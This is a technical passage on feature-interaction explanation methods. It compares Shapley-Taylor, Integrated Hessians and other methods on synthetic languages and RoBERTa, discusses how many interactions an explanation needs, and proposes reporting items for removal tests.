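In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) tested whether interaction methods recover the right pairs of features. They trained small neural networks to tell valid strings of symbols from slightly corrupted ones, until accuracy was 100% on training and test strings. In one language, a string is valid if its first two symbols are the same, so only that pair should interact. In the other, a valid string consists of correctly nested round and square brackets, and each bracket should interact most with its partner.

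For each symbol of interest, they ranked its interactions with all the other symbols. A score of 1 means that the right partner always came first, and random rankings score about 0.5. These are some of the results:

| Method | First two symbols, zero baseline | First two symbols, valid strings | First two symbols, corrupted strings | Brackets, zero baseline | Brackets, other bracket type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
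| Shapley-Taylor | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Removing both symbols | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The column headings give the baseline. The "valid strings" and "corrupted strings" columns average over baselines drawn from those strings. "Other bracket type" swaps round brackets for square ones and vice versa. Integrated Hessians applies Integrated Gradients twice, and Archipelago here measures the score with only the pair in place.

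The choice of baseline mattered as much as the choice of method. With a baseline of zeros, no method in the table recovered the pairs reliably. When the baseline strings changed from valid to corrupted, two methods went from perfect to worse than chance, or the reverse. Shapley-Taylor was the most reliable of the four methods.

The ranking score tests whether a method finds the right pairs, but not whether the sizes or signs of their interactions are right. Measuring the effect of removing both symbols got perfect scores with two of the baselines, even though it doesn't subtract their separate effects and so doesn't measure an interaction.

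Perfect accuracy also doesn't guarantee that the network learned the intended rule. Each corrupted bracket string differs from a valid one in a single bracket, so at least one type of bracket has unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and a network could reach 100% by counting. The near-perfect results make this unlikely, because a network that only counted would treat every closing bracket of the right type alike, and the true partner would rarely stand out.

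The findings did not carry over well to real sentences. Jumelet and Zuidema applied the methods to RoBERTa, trained to judge whether English sentences are grammatical, and checked whether each word interacted most with the word it depends on in the parse tree. Removing both words scored best, at 0.76. Shapley-Taylor scored 0.74 with the zero baseline that had failed on brackets, and lower with sampled words. Either the small languages are a poor guide to real text, or RoBERTa relies less on grammatical links than expected. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody knows which rules RoBERTa actually uses.

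Models known to be additive also make useful controls. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) found interactions in about 71% of the explanations in its benchmark, but its method also reported interactions in some additive models. Testers can run an interaction method on an additive model first to learn how many false positives to expect.

### How many interactions a reader needs

One objection to explaining models with interactions is that nobody can read thousands of interaction scores. Muschalik and colleagues themselves warn that displays of interactions may overload users and lead them to misread the model.

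The evidence suggests that explanations could leave out most interactions. Across the real applications that Muschalik and colleagues tested, adding just pairwise interactions to Shapley values greatly improved the fit. ProxySPEX kept nearly all of its accuracy with about 200 terms, and Sum-of-Parts stopped improving after five groups. In the loan example, the Shapley notice would need only one more line, explaining that a short history and high utilization count only together.

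These results concern fit, so they don't resolve the objection about readers. Two hundred terms are few compared with the number of possible interactions, but far too many for a letter to a refused applicant. None of these experiments tested whether people who see an interaction list predict the model's output better or make better decisions. Muschalik and colleagues also found that when large interactions dominate, a low order is not enough for a good fit.

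An OR of ten sentences takes 1,023 interaction scores, but the rule "any one of these ten sentences is enough" describes it in one line. A sensible compromise is to add interactions in order of size until R² on unseen subsets stops rising much, describe each group in words where a simple rule fits, and report the R². Readers can then see when a short list is incomplete because it explains little of the variance.

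### What to report

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use single-feature attributions. It covers the model and the exact output explained, the definition of a feature, the baseline, what counts as removing a feature, and how the method samples subsets or paths. It also covers the mathematical properties the method satisfies, the number of samples and random seeds, a check that the attribution changes when the model's weights do, at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and known failure modes. They don't present it as an agreed standard.

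How the scores were processed for display deserves more attention. A heatmap of absolute values hides which features lower the model's score, and taking absolute values in a list of interactions would make AND and OR look alike.

The checklist has no item for how additive the model is or what scores were possible. In one of its worked examples, the reported infidelity is 0.012 for a credit-risk model with 14 columns. A reader can't tell whether 0.012 is good without knowing the lowest infidelity any attribution could reach and the variance of the changes being predicted.

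The list below keeps the items from the checklist that matter most for removal tests and adds the missing ones. The last column fills it in for 0.6 × (a OR b) + 0.4c with all three features present:

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | What the scores or ranking should predict | The output depends most on the features with the highest Shapley values (0.3, 0.3 and 0.4) |
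| Baseline | The stand-in for each removed feature | 0 for a, b and c |
| Output scale | Log-odds, probability or another score | The model's raw output, from 0 to 1 |
| Subsets removed | Which features, how many at a time and how often | The top one, two and three, in the order c, a, b |
| Additive fit | R² with and without pairs, and the chance of keeping each feature | 79% without pairs and 100% with them, each feature kept half the time |
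| Reachable range | Lowest and highest possible results, and the average for random rankings | Average fall from 0.47 to 0.60, with 0.53 for random rankings; this ranking gets 0.60 |
| Groups used | Any features removed or scored together | None; treating a and b as one unit would make the model additive |

An average fall of 0.60 is the best any ranking can achieve when testing dependence, but it looks mediocre to a reader who doesn't know that. Knowing which claim is being tested matters just as much. If the tester removes features from the bottom of the same ranking to test sufficiency, the average fall is 0.53. The possible range is still 0.47 to 0.60, but lower is now better, so the same ranking does no better than a random one.
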